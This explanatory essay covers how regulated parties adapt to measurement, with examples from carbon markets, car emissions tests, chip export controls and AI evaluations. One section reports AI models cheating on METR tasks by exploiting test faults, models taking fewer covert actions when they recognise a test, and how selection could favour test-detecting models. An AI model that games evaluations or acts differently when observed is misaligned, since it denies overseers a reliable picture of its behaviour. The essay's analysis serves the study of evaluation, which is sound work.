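Suppose a firm receives a bonus of 100 for every unit by which it beats its target. Each year the regulator moves the target a fraction λ of the way towards the firm's latest performance, so

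new target = old target + λ × (performance − old target).

If the firm does one unit better this year only, it gains 100 now. Next year's target is higher by λ, which costs the firm 100λ. The increase then fades by a fraction λ each year, so the later losses are 100λ(1 − λ), 100λ(1 − λ)² and so on. With a yearly interest rate r, the present value of these losses, as a share of the bonus, is

λ/(1 + r) × [1 + (1 − λ)/(1 + r) + ((1 − λ)/(1 + r))² + …] = λ/(r + λ).

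The firm keeps the rest, which is

1 − λ/(r + λ) = r/(r + λ).

With r = 0.1 and λ = 0.4, the firm loses about 36 in the first year after its improvement, 20 in the second, 11 in the third and 13 in all later years combined. It keeps 20 of the 100. A permanent improvement has the same problem, because each year's extra performance raises later targets.

| Share of the gap closed each year (λ) | Incentive that remains if r = 0.1 |
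|---|---|
| 0.02 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 20% |
| 1 | 9% |

Updating targets quickly gives a regulator better information about firms but weakens their incentive to improve. The regulator could restore the incentive by multiplying the bonus by (r + λ)/r, which is five in the example, but that may be expensive. The formula assumes that the firm deals with the regulator indefinitely and that its own performance alone sets its target. In the example, if ten equal firms share a target based on their average performance, each keeps 92 percent of its incentive. With three firms, each keeps 73 percent, or 20 percent if they act together, the same as a single firm.

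Factory workers understood the ratchet long before economists modelled it. The sociologist Donald Roy described an example in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952), based on eleven months as a drill operator in an American machine shop in 1944 and 1945. His colleagues told him never to hand in more than $1.25 worth of work per hour, even on jobs where he could earn more, because they expected management to cut the rate if he did. One workshop can't show how common this behaviour is, and Roy's account is better evidence of what the workers believed than of what management would have done.

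Charness, Kuhn and Villeval tested the effect in the laboratory in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011). High-productivity subjects often held back early on when the other side could use the information against them. The effect nearly disappeared when either side had to compete for partners. A regulated firm usually has only one regulator and can't switch to another, so its situation is closer to the version without competition.

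### A carbon market that looks ahead

The European Union's carbon market applies an automatic rule to firms that plan years in advance. Power stations, factories and airlines must hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The Union auctions or gives away a limited number of allowances each year, and firms can save unused ones. After the 2008 recession, firms built up a surplus of about 2 billion allowances, and by 2013 the price had fallen to roughly 5 euros a tonne.

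The Market Stability Reserve has adjusted the number of allowances at auction since 2019, following a published formula. If firms hold more than 833 million unused allowances at the end of a year, the Union withholds some allowances from later auctions and puts them in the reserve. If firms hold fewer than 400 million, the reserve releases 100 million. Later amendments required part of the reserve to be cancelled permanently, and about 2.5 billion allowances were cancelled at the start of 2023.

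A 2023 amendment set the reserve's rules in force at the start of 2026. It kept the withdrawal rate at 24 percent of unused allowances until 2030 and provided for cancelling everything in the reserve above 400 million allowances. It also smoothed a jump in the formula. Previously, withdrawals rose from zero to about 200 million once unused allowances passed 833 million. Now, when the total is between 833 and 1,096 million, the reserve takes only the excess over 833 million. Firms held about 1,148 million unused allowances at the end of 2024, so the Union withheld about 276 million from auctions between September 2025 and August 2026. A firm's emissions cut in January 2024 could therefore still affect auctions more than two and a half years later.

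Before the reserve, when one firm emitted less, others used the allowances it freed, so total emissions stayed the same. With cancellation, the total depends on when firms use their allowances. Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2021), in *An Endogenous Emissions Cap Produces a Green Paradox*, showed that a policy that reduces future demand for allowances can therefore raise total emissions.

Suppose the Union auctions 100 allowances now and 70 later. Demand is 100 in both periods, and emissions in each period equal demand minus the price. Firms save allowances until they expect the same price in both periods (ignoring interest), and the reserve cancels half as many allowances as they save.

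| | Price now | Emissions now | Saved | Cancelled | Emissions later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change in demand | 20 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 80 | 160 |
| Demand falls by 15 now | 15 | 70 | 30 | 15 | 85 | 155 |
| Demand falls by 15 later, and firms foresee it | 10 | 90 | 10 | 5 | 75 | 165 |
| Demand falls by 15 later, as a surprise | 20 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 80 | 160 |

Suppose a government announces that it will close its coal power stations in ten years. Firms expect allowances to be cheap by then, so they save fewer today. The price falls, present emissions rise and the reserve has fewer unused allowances to remove. The formula treats a small stock of saved allowances as a sign of scarcity, but here firms save little because they expect plenty. A rule based only on the size of the stock responds in the same way to these opposite causes.

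How much this matters in practice is less certain. The reserve strengthens policies that reduce emissions immediately (second row of the table), so a policy that starts now and continues for years has effects in both directions. The paradox also arises only if present savings influence cancellation. If firms' savings stay below 833 million, the reserve withdraws nothing, and small changes in savings no longer affect the total.

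It also depends on how far ahead firms look. In *Emissions Trading with Rolling Horizons* (2021), Quemin and Trotignon found that a model where firms plan over a limited horizon reproduced the market's history from 2008 to 2018 better than one where they look ahead indefinitely. Firms that plan only a few years ahead would hardly react to a closure planned for ten years later. Governments can also offset the effect, since European law allows a member state that closes a power station to cancel some of its own allowances. Each cancellation requires a separate decision, whereas the reserve works automatically.

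### A pledge to pause

The carbon reserve applies its formula automatically, but a company can rewrite a rule it sets for itself. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, committing to pause development of more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

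The company's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors continued, and that doing so would not help anyone. On this view, a pause by a careful developer lets less careful ones take the lead. The new policy relies more on publishing safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

Chris Painter of METR told the same magazine that the change showed that methods of assessing and controlling risk were falling behind the models' capabilities. He also worried that without fixed triggers, danger could increase gradually without any one moment raising an alarm. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

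The revision resembles the decision to build the levee. Suppose a pledge gains a company 10 units of value through the trust of customers, staff and governments, a pause would lose it 30, and the chance of ever having to pause is 20 percent. The expected loss is 6, so the pledge is worth making. If the trigger comes close, the company already has much of the benefit, and keeping the pledge now means losing 30. It will keep the pledge only if breaking it would lose even more, for instance in trust. Outsiders who can work this out have little reason to rely on the pledge from the start.

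A company that changes its plan because it has learned something new is not being time-inconsistent. Anthropic could say that in 2023 it could only hope other developers and governments would adopt similar limits, and that by 2026 it knew they had not. But it already had strong competitors when it made the pledge, and a promise to pause is most useful when pausing is expensive. The case does not directly test the trigger, because Anthropic changed the policy instead of announcing that it had reached the trigger and would continue anyway. It does show that the trigger applied only as long as the company chose to keep it in the policy, which is why some proposals would give an outside body a say in such changes.

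The new condition also changes what competitors can expect from one another. If every developer promised to pause only when it had a significant lead, at most one would have to pause at any time, and in a close race none would.

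## When the regulated learn how they are measured

A firm under pressure from a rule can change what it does or what the regulator sees. If taxpayers always hid the same three percentage points of violations, as in the first section, the authority could allow for this by lowering its target. But hiding takes effort, so people usually do more of it as the pressure rises.

### A measurement that gives way under pressure

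Suppose taxpayers hide k percentage points of violations for every audit per hundred returns. Write h for the hidden part. Then h = ks, and

recorded rate = x − h = a − (b + k)s.

The authority sees only the recorded rate, so its loop works as before with b + k in place of b. It adjusts the number of audits until the recorded rate meets the target, at

s = (a − target) / (b + k).

The true rate then exceeds the target by ks. The table uses the first audit example, where the violation rate is 20 percent without audits and the target is 10 percent.

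| Response (b) | Hiding (k) | Audits per 100 returns | Recorded rate | Hidden part | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 10% | 2 points | 12% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 10% | 5 points | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10% | 8 points | 18% |

With k = 0.5, the authority stops at four audits per hundred because it believes it has reached its target. Hiding even makes the loop look healthier. If K is 0.4, hiding raises the loop gain from 0.8 to 1, and the recorded error disappears in a single round. If taxpayers then get better at hiding and k rises to 2, recorded violations drop below the target, so the authority cuts audits to 2.5 per hundred and the true violation rate climbs to 15 percent.

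In the last row, taxpayers have replaced most of their compliance with hiding, so 18 percent of returns contain violations, compared with 12 percent in the second row. The sum b + k is 2.5 in both rows, so the number of audits, the recorded rate and the speed of correction are also the same. The authority can't use its own records to tell the two populations apart, because b and k affect those records only through their sum.

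### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, described a related problem in 1975. The Bank had relied on a statistical relationship between the money supply, incomes and interest rates. In 1971 it dropped its ceilings on bank lending and expected to control the money supply through interest rates instead. Banks began to compete for deposits, and the money supply grew much faster than the relationship implied. Goodhart concluded that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

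Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The two versions concern different parts of the loop. Goodhart's regularity connected the Bank's instrument with the quantity it wanted to control, so when the regularity collapses, the response has changed, much as in the Lucas critique. Strathern's version concerns the connection between the measured quantity and the goal behind it, which involves h. Neither effect is certain. Ericsson and Irons, for example, presented the British demand for money as a relationship that survived changes of policy.

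A measure can also mislead when nobody reacts to it. Suppose an agency gives an award to the factories with the fewest recorded accidents. Some of them are safe and others had a lucky year. If luck and real differences contribute equally to the variation in the records, a factory that recorded ten fewer accidents than average has an underlying rate only about five below average. The agency can reduce this selection effect by averaging over more years.

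Averaging doesn't help against gaming, where people stay within the rules but improve the measure more than the outcome. Cheating breaks the rules of the measurement. In 2015, American authorities announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and ran the nitrogen oxide controls fully only during the test. The longer record for carbon dioxide mostly involves less clear-cut behaviour.

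### Two decades of laboratory tests for cars

In 2009, the European Union adopted carbon dioxide standards that limit the average emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, as measured in a laboratory. The European Commission notes that the standards' effect depends on how well the laboratory measurements represent emissions on the road.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has compared cars' official CO2 emissions with their emissions on the road for many years. Its longest series uses fuel records that German drivers enter on a website. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that road emissions exceeded official values by 4 percent for cars registered in 2001 and by about 37 percent for those registered in 2016, an average increase of 2.2 percentage points a year. The gap was larger in an older series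 with more sources, but it grew at a similar rate. It rose from 9 percent in 2001 to 42 percent, according to Auto Express. ICCT's *From laboratory to road* put it at 39 percent in 2017, the first year in some time without an increase.

Between 2009 and 2020, the official average emissions of new cars fell by 26 percent, but Díaz and her co-authors estimate that emissions on the road fell by only 12 percent. In the audit model, this would correspond to a k slightly larger than b.

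Faster driving, more air conditioning and technology that saves more fuel in a laboratory than in traffic can also widen the gap between test and road results. The change of test helps separate these causes. In September 2017, the European Union began replacing the old procedure with WLTP, which is closer to real driving, and a year later it required the new test for all new cars. For cars registered in 2018, the gap was 30 percent against the old test and about 8 percent against the new one. Drivers and roads were the same in both comparisons, so most of the old gap came from the test and from how manufacturers had adapted to it. The improvement was larger than predicted. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reported that researchers expected the new test to cut the gap roughly in half.

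The gap has since reopened, slowly for ordinary cars and quickly for plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that can be charged from the mains. The best evidence comes from the fuel meters required in all new cars with engines since 2021. Díaz and her colleagues analysed readings from about 7.8 million cars.

| Year of registration | Petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid cars | Plug-in hybrids |
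|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% above official value | 265% above |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

Before rounding, the rise for ordinary cars was 1.5 points in two years, about a third of the old pace. A rise this small needs caution because the sample covers 41 percent of these cars registered in 2021 but only 13 percent of those registered in 2023. The German drivers' records show a similar rise, from 8 percent in 2018 to about 12 percent in 2023, but no further increase in 2024. The Government of the Netherlands (2025) reports that Dutch fuel-card data also show the gap for petrol and diesel cars growing again from 2022.

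When the ICCT used drivers' own records to report a gap of 14 percent for 2022, the carmakers' trade association, ACEA, replied that such records were not fully representative and that the official meters had not run long enough to show a trend, according to Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. The objection had some force, since the ICCT's later edition puts the gap in the same kind of records at only 11 to 12 percent for 2021 to 2023. But the meters have since shown a gap five to seven points larger than the drivers' records did. The ICCT suspects that company cars, which are rare on the website, explain much of the difference.

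This switch of data source also affects the ICCT's comparison of official and road emissions. The ICCT finds that official emissions of new cars fell by 28 percent between 2018 and 2023, while road emissions fell by 15 percent. Without fully electric cars, the falls were 16 percent and 1 percent. The road estimates for ordinary cars use drivers' records up to 2020 and meter readings from 2021 onward, and the meter readings are higher. Part of the difference between the official and road declines may therefore come from the change of source, and road emissions probably fell by several percentage points more than the estimates show.

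### Plug-in hybrids and a wrong assumption

The much larger gap for plug-in hybrids comes mostly from the utility factor, the share of driving that the rule assumes a car will do mainly on its battery. Suppose a car emits 160 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery. With a utility factor of 85 percent, its official value is 24 grams. If the owner rarely charges it and drives only 10 percent of the distance on electricity, it emits 144 grams.

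The assumed share rises with the car's electric range, so a manufacturer can lower the official value by fitting a bigger battery, even if owners charge no more often than before. This requires no deception, because the rule rewards electric range even though the outcome depends on charging.

The newest readings suggest that the problem is growing. The campaign group Transport & Environment analysed the 220,000 plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 in the European Environment Agency's latest dataset, which covers 9.9 million cars and vans. Its *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports average emissions of 145 grams per kilometre on the road, against an official 24. For cars registered a year earlier, the figures were 138 and 28, so the official figure fell while emissions on the road rose. Ordinary petrol and diesel cars averaged 169 grams. The Next Web's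 *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* notes that a plug-in hybrid emitting 145 grams still counts as 24 towards its manufacturer's fleet target.

The Union had already started to correct the assumption by lowering the utility factor in 2025, though ICCT's European director, Peter Mock, told New Mobility News (2026) that official values would remain inaccurate. A second correction was due on 29 November 2026. Carmakers lobbied against it, and that weekend the Commission said it was postponing the change until 2030, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). Fakti.bg's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids* adds that the delay covers cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres and that member states and the European Parliament can still object. It also reports that the Commission plans to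 update the factor regularly from road data starting in 2030.

In this case the regulator knows h quite well. It has millions of readings, and in its draft it acknowledges a "significant difference" between results on the road and in the test. Better measurement has not yet closed the loop because the people who set the rule also have to act on the measurements, and they are under pressure not to.

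### Tests that AI models recognise or exploit

AI developers and governments also rely on tests to decide how dangerous a model is. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that models now distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests more often than before. It warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before a model's release.

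METR met the second problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure the time horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time) of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

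| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. That gap equals more than a year of progress at the 89-day doubling time METR had estimated earlier in the year. None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out removes several of the long tasks that matter most, and according to The Decoder, only five of the test's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

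METR regards none of the figures as robust. It instead judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. That is reasonable, but the judgment rests partly on evidence from the company being evaluated. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

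It is harder to measure whether a model recognises a test, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They then used 26 evaluations that differed from the training cases to compare the models before and after training. For OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

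The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers therefore varied this awareness and found that models took fewer covert actions when they thought they were being tested, and more when they did not. They concluded that recognising the tests might explain part of the improvement. Their experiment estimates how much of a good reading depends on the subjects knowing that they are being measured. The tax authority in the last row of the audit table has no such estimate. The estimate covers only models whose reasoning researchers can read, and it may not carry over to others. A regulator also can't assume that h is positive, since OpenAI's comparison in the first section found better behaviour in real use than in matched tests.

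### Tuning to a test and behaving differently in it

A high score can mislead because of what the developer did or because of what the model does, and the two causes need different remedies. A developer may train a model on tasks that closely resemble the test, or keep adjusting it until the score is good. The model then does better on the test than on other work, but it behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. The same is true of a car whose engine suits the speeds used in the laboratory test. Tasks that the developer has never seen will expose the model's weakness.

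New test tasks will not expose a model that acts differently when it recognises a test, if it recognises the new tasks as well. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that detected emissions tests, but a language model can come to behave this way through selection, without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model and discards any that fail a safety test. Ten versions recognise the tests and always pass, while each of the others has an even chance of passing any one test. After three tests, about eleven of the other ninety remain, so the ten that recognise tests have gone from a tenth of the candidates to nearly half. The numbers are invented, but the share of versions that recognise tests will tend to rise whenever recognition makes a pass more likely and the developer discards versions that fail.

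METR drew a similar conclusion from GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because a company that notices and reports obvious faults would probably notice more serious ones too. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. A fall in recorded misbehaviour could therefore mean that training worked or that h has grown. METR says that telling these apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release does not provide.

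### Measuring without warning, and in use

A regulator can try to measure people without their knowledge, or measure what they do in ordinary life instead of in a test. Surprise makes it harder to prepare, since a developer cannot tune a model to tasks it has never seen and a company cannot tidy its records for an inspection it does not expect. But a model that can recognise a test from its content can still behave differently during an unannounced one.

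Fuel meters replace the laboratory test with a record of actual driving, so a manufacturer gains nothing by designing a car for the test. Meter data also show that a single correction for all cars would be unfair, because the gap between test and road results varies by manufacturer. For ordinary cars registered from 2021 to 2023, the average gap was 9 percent for Toyota and 26 percent for Renault and Fiat.

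The ICCT proposes using the readings to lower each manufacturer's future targets in proportion to the growth of its gap. The audit model suggests when such a correction will work. Suppose the authority learns h by examining a small random sample of returns thoroughly enough to find everything hidden in them. With b = 2 and k = 0.5, it finds that h is two percentage points and lowers its recorded target from 10 to 8 percent. The extra audits cause a little more hiding, so the true rate falls to 10.4 percent rather than 10. A second correction brings it to 10.08.

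The same method fails with b = 0.5 and k = 2. At eight audits per hundred returns, 16 percent of returns still contain violations, but the recorded rate is already zero, so no lower target is possible. The authority would have to rely on the thorough sample and ignore the ordinary records. Plug-in hybrids are close to this situation, because their official average of 24 grams can fall little further.

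Measurement in use has its own weaknesses. It is slow, and readings for cars registered in 2024 came out in 2026. It can also be incomplete, because garages and inspectors read many of the meters only when a car comes in and the owner agrees, although new models approved under the next emissions standard will have to send their data wirelessly. Manufacturers supplied all the readings behind the ICCT's figures. That matters little while the readings carry no penalty, but once they determine fines, the same companies will have a reason to influence which cars' readings are reported. The Environment Agency's newest dataset provides some check because it includes readings that 22 member states collected themselves.

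For AI, the developer usually holds the records of real use, and an outside body sees them only if the developer or the law allows it. Monitoring can also miss rare misbehaviour. If a monitor checks 30,000 conversations and finds no serious misbehaviour, it can rule out a rate above about one in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, provided that it can recognise misbehaviour. A widely used model could misbehave less often than that and still do so many times a day. Real use also shows only what people have asked a model to do so far. A regulator needs to know before release whether a model could help someone carry out an attack, so it still has to rely on tests that the model may be able to distinguish from real use.

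## Thresholds and products redesigned to stay below them

Carmakers could tune a car to the laboratory test because the test differs from driving on the road. A threshold gives firms another way to escape a rule, because even when the regulator measures everything correctly, they can change the product until the duties no longer apply.

Suppose every machine with a performance score of 100 or more needs a licence that costs its maker 10 million, and each point of performance a maker gives up costs it 2 million in sales. If a machine would score at least 100 but less than 105, slowing it to just under 100 is cheaper than licensing it. Makers of faster machines buy the licence, and makers of machines already below 100 change nothing. The regulator then finds hardly any machines between 100 and 105 and many just under 100, a pattern economists call bunching. The response b is zero for most products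 and large for the few near the threshold. Slowing a machine by 3 percent can save its maker the whole licence fee, but may hardly change the harm the machine can do.

### Regulation, avoidance and re-regulation

In *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation*, the banking economist Kane (2011) describes the interaction between regulators and banks as a dialectic, a term he takes from the philosopher Hegel. Regulation is the thesis, avoidance and lobbying are the antithesis, and re-regulation is the synthesis, which becomes the next thesis. American savings accounts went through such a cycle. The government capped the interest that banks could pay, and when inflation rose in the 1970s, savers moved their money to money market funds, which the cap did not cover. Regulators then let banks offer accounts that could compete with the funds, and the cap was eventually removed.

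In an older paper, *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, Kane hypothesizes that bank managers adapt more efficiently, on average, than the managers of the several agencies that supervise them. On this hypothesis, avoidance speeds up and re-regulation slows down when the economy or technology changes quickly. The lag in the audit loop would then grow just when the regulator needs it to be shorter.

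### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan's fuel-economy targets fall in steps as cars get heavier, so adding weight to a car just below a step can qualify it for an easier target. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used the bunching of cars at these steps to estimate that manufacturers had made 10 percent of Japanese vehicles heavier in response to the rule, by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars burn more fuel, which works against the policy, and are more dangerous to people outside them. By a rough calculation from the extra deaths, the added weight costs Japan about $1 billion a year.

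This kind of estimate assumes that the number of cars would vary smoothly with weight if there were no steps. The assumption is reasonable because buyers have no reason to prefer the exact weight at which a target changes.

The steps also had a purpose, since any given target is harder to meet with a large car. In a simulation, Ito and Sallee found that weight-based targets were more efficient than a single target for all cars, even though manufacturers added weight to their cars. A single target was more efficient still if manufacturers that beat it could sell their surplus to those that missed it.

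Thresholds don't always cause redesign. Ito and Sallee cite one study in which livestock farms stayed small to remain under a federal limit. In another, firms moved to counties where the Clean Air Act was less strict, but the researchers found no sign that firms had stayed small to qualify for its exemption. A threshold influences firms more when they can cheaply change the feature the regulator measures.

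### Chips made for the Chinese market

American controls on AI chips have led to several rounds of chip redesign and rule revision since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, restricts these chips to keep China from training advanced AI models for military use. In late August 2022, two American chip designers, Nvidia and AMD, received notices limiting what they could export, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022).

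A general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), followed on 7 October, and its chip limits took effect two weeks later. BIS would normally refuse a licence for a chip that reached both of two limits. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists these as a total processing performance of 4,800 and a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Total processing performance is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works with.

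The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so a designer could avoid it by lowering whichever figure was easier to lower. Nvidia lowered the data rate. Its A800 became public in November 2022, about a month after the rule and little more than two months after the notices, and the H800 followed in 2023. Export Compliance Daily describes both as products that Nvidia developed to comply with the controls. They were legal, but BIS came to believe that such chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

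Companies had asked BIS for longer notice of new rules. BIS replied in the next version of the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile supercomputer parts. Chinese companies probably stockpiled some chips anyway, since CSET expected them to fall back on chips they had already imported.

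BIS released that version on 17 October 2023, a year after the first. Its announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), dropped the data rate as a criterion. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it reached either

- a performance of 4,800, or
- a performance of 1,600 together with a performance density of 5.92.

Performance density is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres. BIS added it to stop buyers from combining many small modern chips. A lower performance limit alone would also have covered old chips that BIS did not want to control. Sellers had to notify BIS before selling chips somewhat below these limits, and BIS then had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a licence.

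A maker can lower density by using more silicon. A chip with a performance of 2,300 and a logic area of 360 square millimetres has a density of 6.4, so it needs a licence. Doubling the area to 720 square millimetres at the same performance lowers the density to just below 3.2, and the chip then needs neither a licence nor a notification. But the larger chip costs more to make, so this method is more expensive than slowing a data link.

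Reports of Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, appeared within a month of the 2023 rule. Its published performance was about 2,370 and its published density about 2.9. At that density, a chip needed a notification if its performance was 2,400 or more, and at that performance, it needed one if its density was 3.2 or more, so the H20 was just below both thresholds. In April 2025, eighteen months after the rule, the government required a licence for the H20 as well. By August it was allowing sales again.

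### The H200

In December 2025, President Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has a performance of about 16,000, more than three times the limit in place since 2022 and nearly seven times the performance of the H20. In January 2026, BIS formally began to consider applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the conditions included testing in the United States, a 25 percent tariff and a cap on shipments at half the quantity sold to American customers.

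By 11 May, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 of these chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. These figures come from a congressional report described in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), which notes that approved sales have not necessarily been completed. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of BIS pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

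Beijing then held up the trade. About 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. A researcher at CSET said that China had largely refused to accept deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly sales of the H200 and related licensed chips to China, and said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

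### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies could also rent time on such chips abroad. The 2023 rule required a licence for sales to companies with Chinese parents almost anywhere in the world, but it did not expressly mention renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips. Some of the data centres in these countries would probably have been built anyway, so the imports do not measure avoidance exactly.

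In October 2023, BIS asked for public comments on the risks of renting, and CSET soon identified renting as a gap that officials would probably address within a year. BIS released a rule on remote access 37 months after its request, in mid-November 2026, and the rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence from anyone who knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

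A customer could try to stay below this limit by splitting the work among several data centres. The rule therefore adds up the capacity of linked centres that share workloads, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A customer training one large model would find it hard to avoid such a link, because the chips have to work together. Splitting may still work for answering users' questions, which can run on separate machines. BIS also extended licence requirements to five more countries, including the four in Southeast Asia, because of the risk that buyers would pass chips on (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

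Lawyers disagree with BIS about how new the restriction is. BIS says the 2023 rule already covered renting, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that earlier BIS guidance placed the service of providing computing capacity outside the export regulations. A company that relied on that guidance can hardly be said to have evaded the rule.

### Converging, cycling or changing aims

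The table counts the months from the date of each rule.

| Rule | Limit | Way round it | Became public after | Government's next move after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Performance of 4,800 and data rate of 600 gigabytes per second | A800, then H800 | 1 month | 12 months |
| October 2023 | Performance of 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | H20 | 1 month | 18 months |
| October 2023 | Sales to Chinese-owned companies worldwide | Renting chips abroad | No clear date | 37 months |

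These times fit Kane's hypothesis that firms adapt faster than their regulators. The law does little to slow BIS, which can put a rule into force first and take comments afterwards. Most of the delay came before the rule, while officials decided what to do. The announcement of the remote-access rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes it as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that agencies were split over whether to issue the rule.

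Up to early 2025, the rounds of rule revision and chip redesign looked as if they might converge. The A800 and H800 lost little that mattered for training, whereas the H20 had about a seventh of the H200's processing performance. Each revision forced designers to give up more performance to stay below the threshold. A regulator whose aim had not changed could have continued in this way, making smaller corrections as designers ran out of redesigns that sacrificed little performance.

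Lobbying seems to have done more than engineering to bring about the later changes. No redesign forced the government to restrict the H20 in April and release it in the summer, and the H200 was not built to fit under any limit. In the inspection game, enforcement falls because violations have fallen, but no such fall preceded the H200 decision. Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied for months, arguing that keeping American chips out would help Chinese competitors, and the head of BIS defended the sales as good for American technology. Kane counts lobbying, along with avoidance, as part of the antithesis. In terms of the audit model, the government had changed its target, and a loop cannot settle at any gain while its target keeps jumping.

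The aims may still be changing. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the proper restrictions were in place and no more were needed. China's Ministry of Commerce has promised unspecified countermeasures.

Even so, the controls had some effect. Chinese customers got the much slower H20 instead of Nvidia's best chips, or had to rent computing power abroad. The request to sell them 3.4 million H200-class chips suggests that domestic supplies did not meet their needs. Tencent's president said that the rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. The same article describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models. These patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, which are banned from export to China, but they do not show where the chips were.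 The developers could have used smuggled chips or rented machines abroad. The stated purpose of the controls is to slow Chinese military uses of AI, and how much they have done so remains unknown.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

AI laws set similar thresholds for models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use 10^26. Developers of models above these thresholds have extra duties, such as publishing how they manage severe risks and reporting serious incidents. Some of the state duties apply only to companies with large revenues.

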